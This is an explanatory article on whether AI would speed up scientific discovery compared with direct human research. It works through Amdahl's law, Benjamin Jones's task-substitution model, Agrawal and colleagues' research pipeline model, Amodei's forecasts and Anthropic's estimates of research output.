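# How much AI could speed up scientific discovery, compared with human researchers doing the work directly

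## The two routes to a discovery and what "faster" means

Scientific research involves both cognitive and physical work. Researchers can do the cognitive work, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses, planning experiments and analysing data, at a computer. The physical work requires chemicals, instruments, animals or patients. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of the cognitive work, and some developers expect it to do nearly all. How much sooner that would bring discoveries, if at all, depends partly on what human researchers would have achieved in the same years without AI.

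Much of the public argument is about cancer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in *Abundant Intelligence* that AI might work out how to cure cancer with ten gigawatts of compute (data centres that draw roughly as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce). He expects similar gains in materials science and energy, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist who directs a programme at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues instead in its podcast episode *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back a cure more than a shortage of intelligence does.

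The practical question behind the disagreement is whether people have to build very capable AI before they can cure diseases and get cheap clean energy, or whether they could do so by working on those problems directly.

### The AI route, the direct route and the tool-assisted route

The AI route to a discovery is to build AI systems that carry out the research largely by themselves. Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, is an early example. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how it looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin surveyed the literature and hypothesised that boosting phagocytosis, the process by which certain cells at the back of the eye clear debris, might help. It then evaluated candidate molecules, and people tested ten of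 them in the laboratory. Robin analysed the results, found one molecule that worked in cell culture, and proposed a second batch. The best of that batch was ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma.

Robin proposed every hypothesis, chose every experiment and did every data analysis, while people did all the laboratory work. Robin therefore took the AI route only for cognitive tasks. The work took two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to the submission of a paper. Robin produced a candidate treatment, and the developers acknowledge in a summary from Nature Asia that such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

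On the direct route, funders pay for staff, experiments, data collection and trials to work on the problem itself, without waiting for AI that can do research. Structural biologists built the Protein Data Bank this way, working out protein shapes by experiment over generations and collecting them in a shared archive. Building an equivalent for cancer research would also be a direct-route project. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that none exists, and that scientists would have to collect much of the missing data at the pace of natural ageing.

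The tool-assisted route lies in between. Human researchers run the project and use AI models, each trained for one scientific task, for particular steps. The drugmaker Eli Lilly, for example, uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2026) that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps one thousandth of the kinds of problems in drug discovery, and that the future lies in building many more narrow models. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes this route instead of building AI that matches or exceeds people across the board. It recommends giving biologists and chemists powerful tools and letting them do the science. It concedes that cures for all diseases would then take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

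Few people in the dispute reject AI altogether. Javorsky's road map for cancer includes more resources for the AI tools that are already making progress in oncology, as she explained in AI Nexus Daily's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026). She doubts the need for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

### Four meanings of "faster"

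A speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, so work that used to take ten days and now takes two has a speed-up of 5. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what it refers to, which could be at least four things: the time to finish a task, the time to finish a project, a field's rate of progress, or the date when people benefit.

The largest speed-ups are for single tasks. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) present a system that runs biomedical analyses in minutes, and they say the same analyses take people months. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects many such figures. In one example, a system wrote an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic in 8 minutes. Human editors report taking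 10 to 40 hours, so the system was 75 to 300 times faster.

A project runs from the question to a tested answer and contains many tasks, so speeding up one task doesn't necessarily speed up the whole project as much. Protein binders are an example. These are small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, which is how many modern drugs work, and engineers have typically needed months to design one. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude design some. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, physical validation still takes weeks, whatever the software. The project will still need those weeks, however short the design task becomes.

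A field's rate of progress is how fast some chosen outcome, such as survival with a disease or the cost of power, improves per year. This rate can rise without any project getting shorter. If a funder pays for ten 10-year projects at once instead of one, ten results arrive in year ten, but none arrives early. Laboratory robots often produce this kind of gain. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times the rate of a chemist who needs half a day for each. It handled 16 samples in parallel, so much of the gain was in throughput (results per week), and the typical reaction was sped up by far less than 40 times. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2024), forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is also a claim about a field's rate of progress.

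The date when people benefit comes last, and AI may bring it forward by much less than the date of discovery. In December 2026 Altman said that a year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. In the same interview, reported in EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, he said a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, production and regulatory approval. These statements are compatible because the first is about research output and the second is about when patients benefit.

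Saving time is also different from saving money. A laboratory might halve its bill for a project and finish on the same day as before, or pay double to finish early. Reports often combine the two. Hebenstreit and colleagues, for example, cite industry estimates of a 25 to 50% cut in "cost and time". Because of its fixed costs, an automated laboratory that pays for itself over thousands of experiments may be a poor choice for a single small project.

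The number of papers measures neither. One automated system for computer science research got through about 50 ideas in 12 hours, but that count doesn't show how many were any good. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman observes that AI makes it easier to produce papers but not knowledge. Some academics put it more strongly, describing OpenAI's recent stream of science papers as a "giant bomb", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*.

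### Amdahl's law

A task can become hundreds of times faster without making the whole project much faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains when part of the work has to run in sequence.

Suppose a project takes time T. AI affects a share p of that time and makes it s times as fast, and everything else stays as it was. The affected part now takes pT/s and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one, T cancels out:

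speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). No improvement confined to the affected share can produce a larger overall speed-up than this.

A hypothetical ten-year project spends three years on design and seven on testing. If AI takes over only the design, then p, the share of project time that AI takes over, is 0.3.

| What changes | Design (years) | Testing (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
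|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Design ten times as fast | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 1.37 |
| Instant design | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Testing twice as fast | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.54 |
| Design ten times and testing twice as fast | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.63 |

Going from very fast design to instant design saves less than four months. Doubling the speed of testing saves more time than making design instant. Testing is the bottleneck here, meaning the step that limits how fast the whole process can go, even if the other steps speed up.

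Critics of the AI companies often use this arithmetic. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, and calculates a speed-up of about 1.4 times even with perfect AI. Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a research project, in which case doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The calculations are correct, but the results depend heavily on the shares, which are rough guesses or assumptions. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which works through a similar case for chip design, points out that if AI also speeds up the checking and debugging, the affected share is larger and so is the maximum speed-up.

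The formula extends to any number of stages. If stage 1 takes up a share w₁ of the original time and becomes s₁ times as fast, and so on for the others, *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the total as

speed-up = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a hypothetical case of this kind, a biomedical project that takes 36 months: 24 of cognitive work, 9 of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and 3 of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. They assume a future AI that makes the cognitive work 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and waiting rises from 8% of the total time to 83%. If the AI speeds up only the cognitive work, the project still takes about a year.

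The affected share varies greatly between fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can require almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A large speed-up in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that biomedicine will see a similar one.

Amdahl's law treats the split between the two parts as fixed, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out in the context of computer hardware. That assumption may fail for research, because better design could change how much testing a project needs. Suppose that in the ten-year example four of the seven years of testing go on candidates that fail, and that better design avoids three of those years. The total drops to 4.3 years and the speed-up rises to 2.3, well above the ceiling of 1.43 that a fixed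 split implies. This is probably the most important point on which optimists and critics differ. The critics' arithmetic holds if intelligence only makes the thinking quicker, but it understates the gain if good thinking also replaces some experiments, by an amount that depends on how many it replaces.

Researchers might also use the time they save to take on more work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 response to Amdahl's law, which assumes that people with more computing power tackle more problems in the same time. Taking on more work would raise a field's output without making any particular cure arrive sooner.

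Some companies are already working to speed up the slow part, experimental testing. Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules designs drugs. To work that fast, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory and not from the AI. That slightly overstates the case, because once testing takes a day, a month of human design would become the new bottleneck.

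### Faster than what?

Every speed-up in the table measures a new way of working against the old one. Anyone deciding where to put money needs instead to compare the AI route with its counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise. The same money and years could have gone to staff, experiments and trials on the human route, so the counterfactual is what that work would have produced.

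The choice of baseline can change whether AI counts as the faster route. Suppose an AI that does design ten times as fast costs as much as extra test sites that would double the speed of testing. The AI gives a speed-up of 1.37 over the original ten years, but it produces the result about ten months later than spending the same money on test sites would.

If the AI does not exist yet, the time needed to build it also counts. If that takes three years, a team that waits for the AI finishes after 10.3 years, later than a team that started by hand on the first day. With this split between design and testing, waiting saves time only if it lasts less than 27% of the time the direct route would need, which is 2.7 years for a ten-year problem and almost eleven for a forty-year one. The AI route therefore looks best where people are furthest from an answer. One AI system could also serve thousands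 of projects, while a test site serves a few, and a comparison based on a single project misses this advantage.

Altman writes in his essay that if compute is scarce, people will have to choose between using it to cure cancer and using it to tutor every student on earth, so he proposes building more. His options do not include funding laboratories or clinical trials, which also compete for capital.

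In practice, it is hard to observe when people would have made a discovery without AI, but a dispute in September 2026 came unusually close to showing this. Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, had found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme, which the company said nobody had catalogued before. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already discovered it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre's team had also been sharing its research with Claude, and he wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which the company denies. If Mestre is right about who came first, the AI did not bring this finding forward, and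 the 21 hours measure only how long the task took. Other biologists objected that spotting an odd pattern is often easy, and that the discovery lies in working out what the system does. If nobody in Copenhagen had been studying the enzyme, the AI would have brought the finding forward by the months or years until somebody else found the pattern, but there would be no way to measure that time.

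## How bottlenecks limit the gain from intelligence

Amdahl's law describes a single project in which the split between kinds of work stays fixed. But when AI makes part of the work cheaper, someone who funds a whole field can spend the savings on the part that AI can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models this choice to calculate how much faster a field could progress, per dollar, if AI became extremely good at some of the work. In his model, the speedup depends much more on how many of the tasks AI can do than on how well it does them.

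### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a large number of tasks. For a cancer drug, these include finding the mutation behind the tumour, working out the structure of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some. "Machines" means all research equipment, from microscopes and centrifuges to AI.

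The output of a task is the amount of labour or machinery that goes into it, multiplied by how productive that labour or machinery is. Jones then combines the outputs of all the tasks into a rate of progress:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

- Z is the outcome whose yearly improvement counts as progress, such as survival with a heart condition.
- r is the output of a single task.
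- θ (theta) describes how well extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, and the further below zero it is, the worse the tasks substitute for each other.
- φ (phi) describes whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises.
- ζ (zeta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The part in brackets is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so high productivity at one task can make up for low productivity at another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of a cancer laboratory that has a productivity of 1 at every task and then becomes infinitely productive at half of them. The ordinary average would be infinite, but the harmonic mean of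 1 and infinity is 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the laboratory's productivity at its worst task.

Economists often express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − θ). A θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. An elasticity below 1 means that the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the gain from adding more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this measure to AI research, where the two inputs are computing power and researchers' thinking.

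Finally, a research team has a fixed budget, which it divides between wages and machines to make progress as fast as possible. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. At given wages and prices, the rate of progress is proportional to the budget. This gives a simple way to compare better AI with human researchers doing the work directly.

### What infinitely good machines would add

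To estimate how much a small improvement in machines speeds up progress, Jones multiplies the improvement by machines' share of research spending. Wages make up about two thirds of that spending in the United States and other rich countries, so he sets the machines' share at one third. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, progress therefore speeds up by about a third of 1%. The effect shrinks as machines improve, because the tasks they do become cheaper and take up less of the budget.

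Suppose that machines become infinitely good at their present tasks, and that θ is −1. With this value of θ, if the team has divided its budget well, a task's share of spending is also its share of what holds progress back. Removing the machine tasks as a constraint leaves two thirds of what held progress back, so progress becomes 1/(2/3) = 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The team can also move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to the human tasks. Their funding rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. Together, the two effects make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

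The same reasoning works for any set of tasks. If u is the share of today's spending that goes on tasks AI doesn't improve, then with θ = −1

ceiling on the speed-up = 1/u²

Much of the spending on machines goes to particle accelerators, telescopes, buildings and materials, which AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, u is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, and the ceiling is (6/5)² = 1.44. If AI does all the machine tasks and 25% of the human ones, which account for two thirds of spending, u is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the ceiling is 2² = 4. If AI does all the machine tasks and 90% of the human ones, u is 1/10 × 2/3 = 1/15, and the ceiling is 15² = 225.

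All these ceilings assume infinite productivity, but finite improvements achieve most of the possible speed-up when AI does only the tasks machines already do. Making machines ten times as productive gives a speed-up of 1.68, and making them a hundred times as productive gives 2.04. Further increases in productivity add at most another 0.21.

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it produces a tenfold speed-up. For comparison, the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by roughly 10 to 20 times. For a ceiling of 10, u has to be 1/√10, or about 0.32. Human tasks account for 0.67 of spending today, so people can keep at most 0.32/0.67, or 47%, of their present tasks. If AI takes over only the other 53%, it has to be infinitely productive to reach the tenfold speed-up. The requirement falls sharply as AI takes over more. Machines need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now if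 AI takes over 60% of human tasks, and about ten times if it takes over 80%.

Automating every task would also bring only a limited gain if the machines were no better than today's. In Jones's example, machines do half of all tasks for a third of the money and are four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over the remaining tasks with the same advantage, progress would speed up by 2.25 times. If they were no cheaper than people for the same output on those tasks, progress wouldn't speed up at all.

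The larger ceilings are probably too generous, because they assume that AI makes all research equipment infinitely productive, including accelerators and telescopes. Jones notes that the high multiples would be further out of reach without this assumption. Suppose again that AI can do only half of the machine tasks. The other half, which account for a sixth of today's spending, then stay as they are, however many human tasks AI automates. With 90% of human tasks automated, the ceiling on the speed-up drops from 225-fold to 18-fold. With all of them automated, it is 36-fold. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 78% of human tasks instead of 53%.

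Much smaller gains would still matter. According to Jones, if AI sped up economic growth by 1.44 times, from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as today. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as rich.

Because progress is proportional to the budget, a funder who could hire as many scientists as needed at today's wages could match machines that were infinitely good at their present tasks by spending 2.25 times as much. For medical research that would be a very large sum, but countries have made bigger increases in wartime. Nobody could match a speed-up of 225 by spending more. The economic case for waiting for AI that can do research therefore depends on AI taking over most human tasks, including many of the physical ones.

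### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these numbers use θ = −1. For other values, the ceiling is 1/u raised to the power 1 − 1/θ. In the table, machines stay at a third of spending and AI does its tasks infinitely well.

| Tasks that AI does | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 | θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All machine tasks | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
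| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 27 | 9 | 5.2 | 3 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 58 | 15 |
| Share of human tasks needed for a tenfold speed-up | 30% | 53% | 68% | 85% |

The top two rows of the table change little with θ. The gain is modest at every value of θ if AI only improves the work that machines already do, and large at every value if AI takes over 90% of human tasks. The value of θ matters most in between, where automating half of human research would triple the rate of progress or multiply it by 27, depending on θ. As θ approaches zero, the ceiling on the gain disappears.

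The figure of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, based on how results varied with the inputs. θ was below zero in every field and around −1 in the median one. The inputs that varied were people, not machines, but Jones argues that the same principles apply. That is reasonable for the sign of θ, since a weak contributor and a neglected task probably reduce a project's results in similar ways. It is less convincing for the exact value, because the ceilings depend on what happens when one input becomes thousands of times better than the others, and no team has ever contained two people with so large a difference in ability.

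Jones gives other reasons to expect a low θ. Amdahl's law is itself a harmonic mean, so computers made of fast and slow parts have a θ of −1. In many projects a single failure ruins everything, as when a rocket has no engine, which implies a θ of zero or below. He also points to research tools that are already far better than people. A computer can run a regression, the standard statistical method in economics, on a million observations in seconds, which would take a lifetime by hand. Yet progress in understanding the economy doesn't seem to have sped up anything like tenfold since statistical software arrived.

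This last argument is suggestive, but nobody knows how fast economics would have moved without the software. Jones conceded in the talk that it is hard to say what to measure. New tools also change what researchers attempt, and Jones says they may create new tasks for people. In a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes how computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important work. The old tasks got enormously faster, and the physicists used the gain to take on harder questions.

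Even so, economists with different expectations of AI treat research tasks as dependent on each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI systems taking over AI research, assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1, and so a negative θ. A θ of around −1 is a sensible working assumption, but the results can change a lot with its value.

Bottlenecks can limit the gain a second time, after the research is done. A longer life depends on many organs, so a cure for cancer would still leave people exposed to heart disease, dementia and other diseases. Charles I. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, and it applies to the economy as well. He points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The speed-up in one field's research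 is therefore too high an estimate of the speed-up in health or living standards as a whole.

### When better designs save tests

Jones's formula has no direct way to show that a good idea can make an experiment unnecessary. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a model that does. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. A scientist's productivity is the product of four numbers:

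productivity = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the probability that the team comes up with a question in a given period. β measures how likely the team is to find a promising idea by combining existing ones. γ is the probability that a design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. Productivity means the percentage growth in the stock of working ideas per scientist.

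Suppose a team already has a question and an idea, and is looking for a molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If a fraction γ of designs work, the team needs 1/γ tests on average to find one that does. When one design in a hundred works, that means 100 tests, or ten scientist-years if each scientist runs ten tests a year. AI that raises γ to one in ten cuts this to ten tests, or one scientist-year. Output per scientist rises tenfold, although testing is no faster.

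Jones's formula gives a very different answer for a similar case. If design accounts for 30% of spending and AI does it infinitely well, the ceiling with θ = −1 is 1/0.7², or about 2. The answers differ because Jones counts better design as more design work, whereas Agrawal and colleagues count it as fewer wasted tests.

Multiplication also removes the kind of bottleneck that Jones describes, because doubling any of the four numbers doubles productivity, however low the other three are. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, says that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole pipeline. Slow testing does lower overall productivity, but it doesn't reduce the percentage gain from better design, as it would in Jones's model. That gain is limited instead because no probability can exceed 1. If one design in a hundred works today, perfect design multiplies productivity by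 100, but if one in three works, it multiplies productivity by only 3.

The strength of this argument depends on what the test measures. Agrawal and colleagues treat a test as conclusive, so a molecule that binds counts as a success. But a molecule can bind perfectly and still be toxic, or bind to a protein that doesn't matter for the disease. AI could therefore raise γ tenfold for binding but do much less to raise the chance that a drug works in patients. That chance matters more to patients, and it is harder to train an AI to predict because there are far fewer results to learn from.

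Oettl's comparison of three industries shows how much the testing stage varies. In drug discovery, AI can search through an enormous number of possible molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, AI can lay out a circuit in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to choose the architecture, make the chip and check that it is reliable. In software, testing also takes place on a computer, so AI can repeat all four stages thousands of times without making or testing anything physical.

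Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will stay indispensable for about the next ten years, especially for guessing at explanations when data are scarce. Their own evidence makes this look uncertain. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require guessing a rule from a few examples. AI systems scored in the low single digits when it came out in 2025 and reached 54% by January 2026, close to the 60% that an individual typically scores. Agrawal and colleagues expect some gap to persist across the full range of things that people judge well. If the gap closes, AI could raise α and β as well as γ, leaving δ as the main limit.

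### Amodei's case that intelligence finds ways round

The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence", which Jones sets out to quantify, comes from Amodei. His analogy is an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. He asks what would play the part of the planes if intelligence became abundant, and lists five things:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
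- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- Constraints from people, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and habits that are slow to change.
- The laws of physics.

Amodei therefore rejects the idea that a very capable AI would transform the world within days. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social factors limit progress so much that better intelligence would add little. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to do. He repeats this definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

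His main reply to the bottleneck argument is that other factors would hold intelligence back heavily at first, but AI would later find ways around many of them, though never around the laws of physics. It might develop cell cultures that replace experiments on live animals, design instruments that collect missing data, or improve the science enough to make trials smaller and cheaper.

In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new method such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets, which suggests that skill matters more than resources. Many could also have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took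 another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

This is the reasoning behind his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, since many projects can run in parallel. But he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and can't be rushed.

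The evidence about past discoveries is the strongest part of this case, but it is selective. Researchers had to find out by experiment how the bacterial system behind CRISPR worked, even though with hindsight CRISPR looks like an idea that somebody could have had at any time. Amodei doesn't say how much of the 25 years those experiments took. He also picks out discoveries that succeeded, whereas a fair test would have to include equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory.

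Amodei's estimate also depends on the degree of substitution, which θ describes. Suppose that major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while everything else continues as before. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If they combine as a harmonic mean, it becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei reaches his tenfold estimate by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

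### What the model captures and what it leaves out

Jones's model can represent Amodei's AI fairly well. In the model, millions of cheap geniuses won't produce a tenfold speed-up if θ is −1 and computers can do at most half of human research tasks. Amodei expects AI to do or direct nearly everything biologists do. But if an AI plans an experiment and a technician carries it out, the planning is automated and the bench work is still a human task. So Jones and Amodei disagree more about how much research needs people to do physical work, and how soon robots could do it instead, than about how clever AI will become.

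People could measure this. Jones suggests splitting real projects into small tasks and comparing how well, and how cheaply, people and AI do them. PaperBench did part of this by splitting 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system at the time, in 2025, completed 21% of them. Current systems are much more capable, and machine learning happens almost entirely on computers, so this figure is weak evidence about biology. A similar count for drug discovery would be more useful here than another forecast of how intelligent AI will be.

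The model is weaker on new kinds of experiment. Jones uses a fixed list of tasks and assumes the share that machines can do, rather than explaining it. If cell cultures replaced a year of animal tests, he could count this as one more automated task, but the model doesn't predict how likely that change is or how long it would take. Amodei's argument depends on changes of this kind. The model is a reasonable guide for the first few years, since it takes time to invent a method and convince others to trust it, but over decades its ceilings could be too low.

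These estimates could also be too high. Half of the gain in the 2.25 case came from moving money to human tasks, and Jones assumes that more money always buys proportionally more output. Extra money can pay for more trials at once, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years. Jones also holds wages fixed. If every field tried to hire more laboratory staff at the same time, wages would rise and the money would buy less.

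The long-run effect depends on φ. If φ is −1, then once Z has doubled, the same effort produces half as much improvement per year, so a tenfold boost from AI would have shrunk to five times the original rate. Jones thinks φ is below 1 for both economic growth and computer chips, so he expects a burst of AI capability to raise growth more at first than later.

The growing difficulty of research weakens Amodei's forecast less than one might expect, because human researchers without AI would face the same harder problems, only later. If budgets stayed constant both with and without AI, researchers with a lasting tenfold boost would reach any given level of medicine in a tenth of the time, whatever the value of φ.

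The forecast is harder to meet when human research grows, as it tends to. Suppose that research effort would rise by 2% a year with or without AI. A century of human research would then contain as much effort as 319 years at today's level. With a tenfold boost, researchers would need about 25 years to match that century, but only about eight to match its first 50 years. On these assumptions, a tenfold boost is enough for the lower end of Amodei's range, 50 years of progress in ten, but not for the upper end, 100 years in ten. The upper end would take a 29-fold boost from the start. With θ = −1, AI would then have to take over at least 72% of human research tasks, or 97% if it could do only half of the machine tasks.

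## Estimates of the overall speed-up

Jones's model can't produce a forecast without an estimate of how much of a field's research AI can do. Jones proposed estimating this task by task, and he is now a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which attempts to do so for all of science. Google, OpenAI and a group at the Medical University of Vienna have also made estimates. Some of the figures come from models, some from scientists' impressions of how much time AI saves them today, and some are guesses about the future. None of the four groups timed whole research projects with and without AI.

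### Anthropic's model of research output

Anthropic's economists started with SciNet, a catalogue that divides research in 34 fields into 7,262 tasks and estimates how many hours a year scientists spend on each. Lukas Althoff, another lead author, had built it with Cristian Alamos. They had a large language model write the catalogue, then checked it against thousands of papers and a public collection of laboratory protocols. A language model also judged how well AI could do each task in theory, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

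The economists then calculated that if scientists everywhere used AI for what it can already do, the same budget could produce 1.96 times as much research in computer science, 2.02 times as much in statistics and 1.41 times as much in chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026).

These multiples seem to depend mainly on how many hours AI can take over. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), reports Anthropic's estimate that AI could take over 27 to 52% of the hours researchers put into a new piece of work, with a median of 38%. If AI does a share h of the hours without using any of the researchers' time, and they spread the time they save over the remaining work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − h). This factor is 1.37 for 27% and 2.08 for 52%, and all three multiples fall between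 those values. If a language model has misclassified which tasks AI can do, the multiples will be wrong by a similar amount.

Nobody has observed gains of this size, although 新智元 writes as if Claude had already doubled output in statistics. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, all from personal subscriptions, but kept only labels for each session, such as "chemistry" or "data cleaning". The labels show what scientists use Claude for but don't measure whether they finish sooner. They are also rough. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the classifier picked the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69%.

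The sessions lend some support to the scores and make their ranking of tasks believable. For the fifth of tasks on which AI scored highest, scientists used Claude two to four times as much as expected from the hours they spend on those tasks. They hardly used it for the lowest fifth, which includes most physical tasks. The 38% is less certain, because a scientist may use Claude for a task and still do most of the work.

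In Anthropic's more ambitious scenario, AI does all the non-physical work. Output rises 15- to 16-fold in computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. For a field with that split, Amdahl's law gives a maximum speed-up of 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, and Jones's formula with θ = −1 gives 6.25 times if researchers' time is the only cost. Anthropic's three- to fourfold estimate lies between the two. Most research on medicine and new energy materials needs laboratories, so the 16-fold increase reported in headlines is a poor estimate for either field.

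Even a speed-up of three to four times may be too high. Radar Digital notes that the simulations don't fully count spending on equipment and materials. Scientists who run three times as many experiments need roughly three times as many chemicals, and AI doesn't make those cheaper. Suppose equipment and materials make up a third of the cost of each result, in line with the share Jones uses for machines. If an hour of work yields 3.5 times as much as before, a dollar yields only 1/((2/3)/3.5 + 1/3) = 1.9 times as much. The correction should be smaller if the simulations already include some of these costs.

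The simulations also leave out the quality of hypotheses. About two thirds of the sessions in the ordinary version of Claude were for data analysis and writing, and 4.2% were for generating ideas. Yet the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries. They also ranked data gathering above data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Counting hours gives an hour of formatting tables the same weight as an hour of choosing the question, so it could overstate or understate the effect on discovery.

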